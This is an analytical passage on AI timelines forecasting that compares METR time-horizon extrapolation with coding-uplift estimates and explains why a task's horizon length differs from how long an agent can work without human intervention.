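METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises the AI Futures Model because a single parameter, which sets how much easier or harder each successive doubling becomes, can move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. It proposes a model with eight parameters instead of 33. Kokotajlo's own April median of mid-2028 also relied on more than steady growth, since the 80% horizon of Opus 4.6, 70 minutes in February, would not reach a working year until September 2029 if it doubled every four months.

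In April the forecasters still called METR's trend the best single piece of evidence on coding automation. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead saw "huge weaknesses" in relying on it (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). They didn't know which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does, and people disagreed strongly about whether growth in the horizon would be faster than exponential.

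They now prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2 and the required uplift at 20, and assumed that uplift minus one doubles every five months. Growing from 1 to 19 on that measure takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. This method needs no success curve, because time that engineers lose to an agent's failures already lowers the uplift. It does depend on knowing the present uplift, and much of the evidence for that comes from employees' own estimates. Horizons, uplift and company revenue all gave similar dates, which is mildly reassuring about the horizon method.

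*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published in November, relied even less on time horizons. All of its forecasters now expect an AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Their main evidence was METR's investigation of the pace of progress at Anthropic, so a mistake about the shape of METR's success curve would barely change that forecast.

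### Why 27 hours is not a shift length

A horizon measures the difficulty of a single task, not how long an agent can keep working before someone has to step in. Suppose an agent with a 27-hour horizon gets 27 one-hour tasks, each with an independent chance of success. On the exponential curve, it has a 50% chance of completing all of them, the same as its chance of completing one 27-hour task. The two chances are equal only when the hazard is constant. On the log-logistic curve in the first table, the agent succeeds on 94% of one-hour tasks and has a 22% chance of completing all 27. On the Weibull curve, that chance is 16%.

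A long project may be more like the queue than a single long task. Cotra argues that people can't usefully divide the work of debugging one failing test, but they can split a month's work into parts, and they nearly always split work that takes years. If splitting worked perfectly, agents that could consistently do 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size. Cotra doubts that it will fully work, because breaking up a six-month project so that nobody needs to understand the whole might take two months.

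The word "consistently" matters because a working year contains 25 pieces of 80 hours. If one failed piece ruins a year-long project, an agent that succeeds on 80% of pieces finishes 0.4% of projects, and one that succeeds on 99% finishes 78%. At the current pace, h50 would reach 80 hours around May 2027, but h99 would not do so until between March and December 2029, depending on the curve. If each piece could be checked accurately and with little effort, however, an agent with a 50% chance of success on each attempt would need only two attempts per piece on average, provided its failures were due to chance.

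The time people spend checking and repairing an agent's work is a better guide to its autonomy than any single time horizon. METR warns that doubling the horizon doesn't double the degree of automation. An agent that needs half as many interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention will take longer. To estimate how much time an agent saves, METR would need to know how long people spend writing instructions, waiting, checking output and doing parts of the work themselves. It suggests getting this data from screen recordings or coding tool logs.

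Most work that takes people months involves other people, but the tasks in METR's earlier suite are all self-contained, and none has an agent go back and forth with a person. METR asks whether an agent with a three-year horizon could do a three-year project with a manager's usual feedback, or with no feedback. We can't tell from a horizon measured on these tasks, even if the success curve never changes shape.
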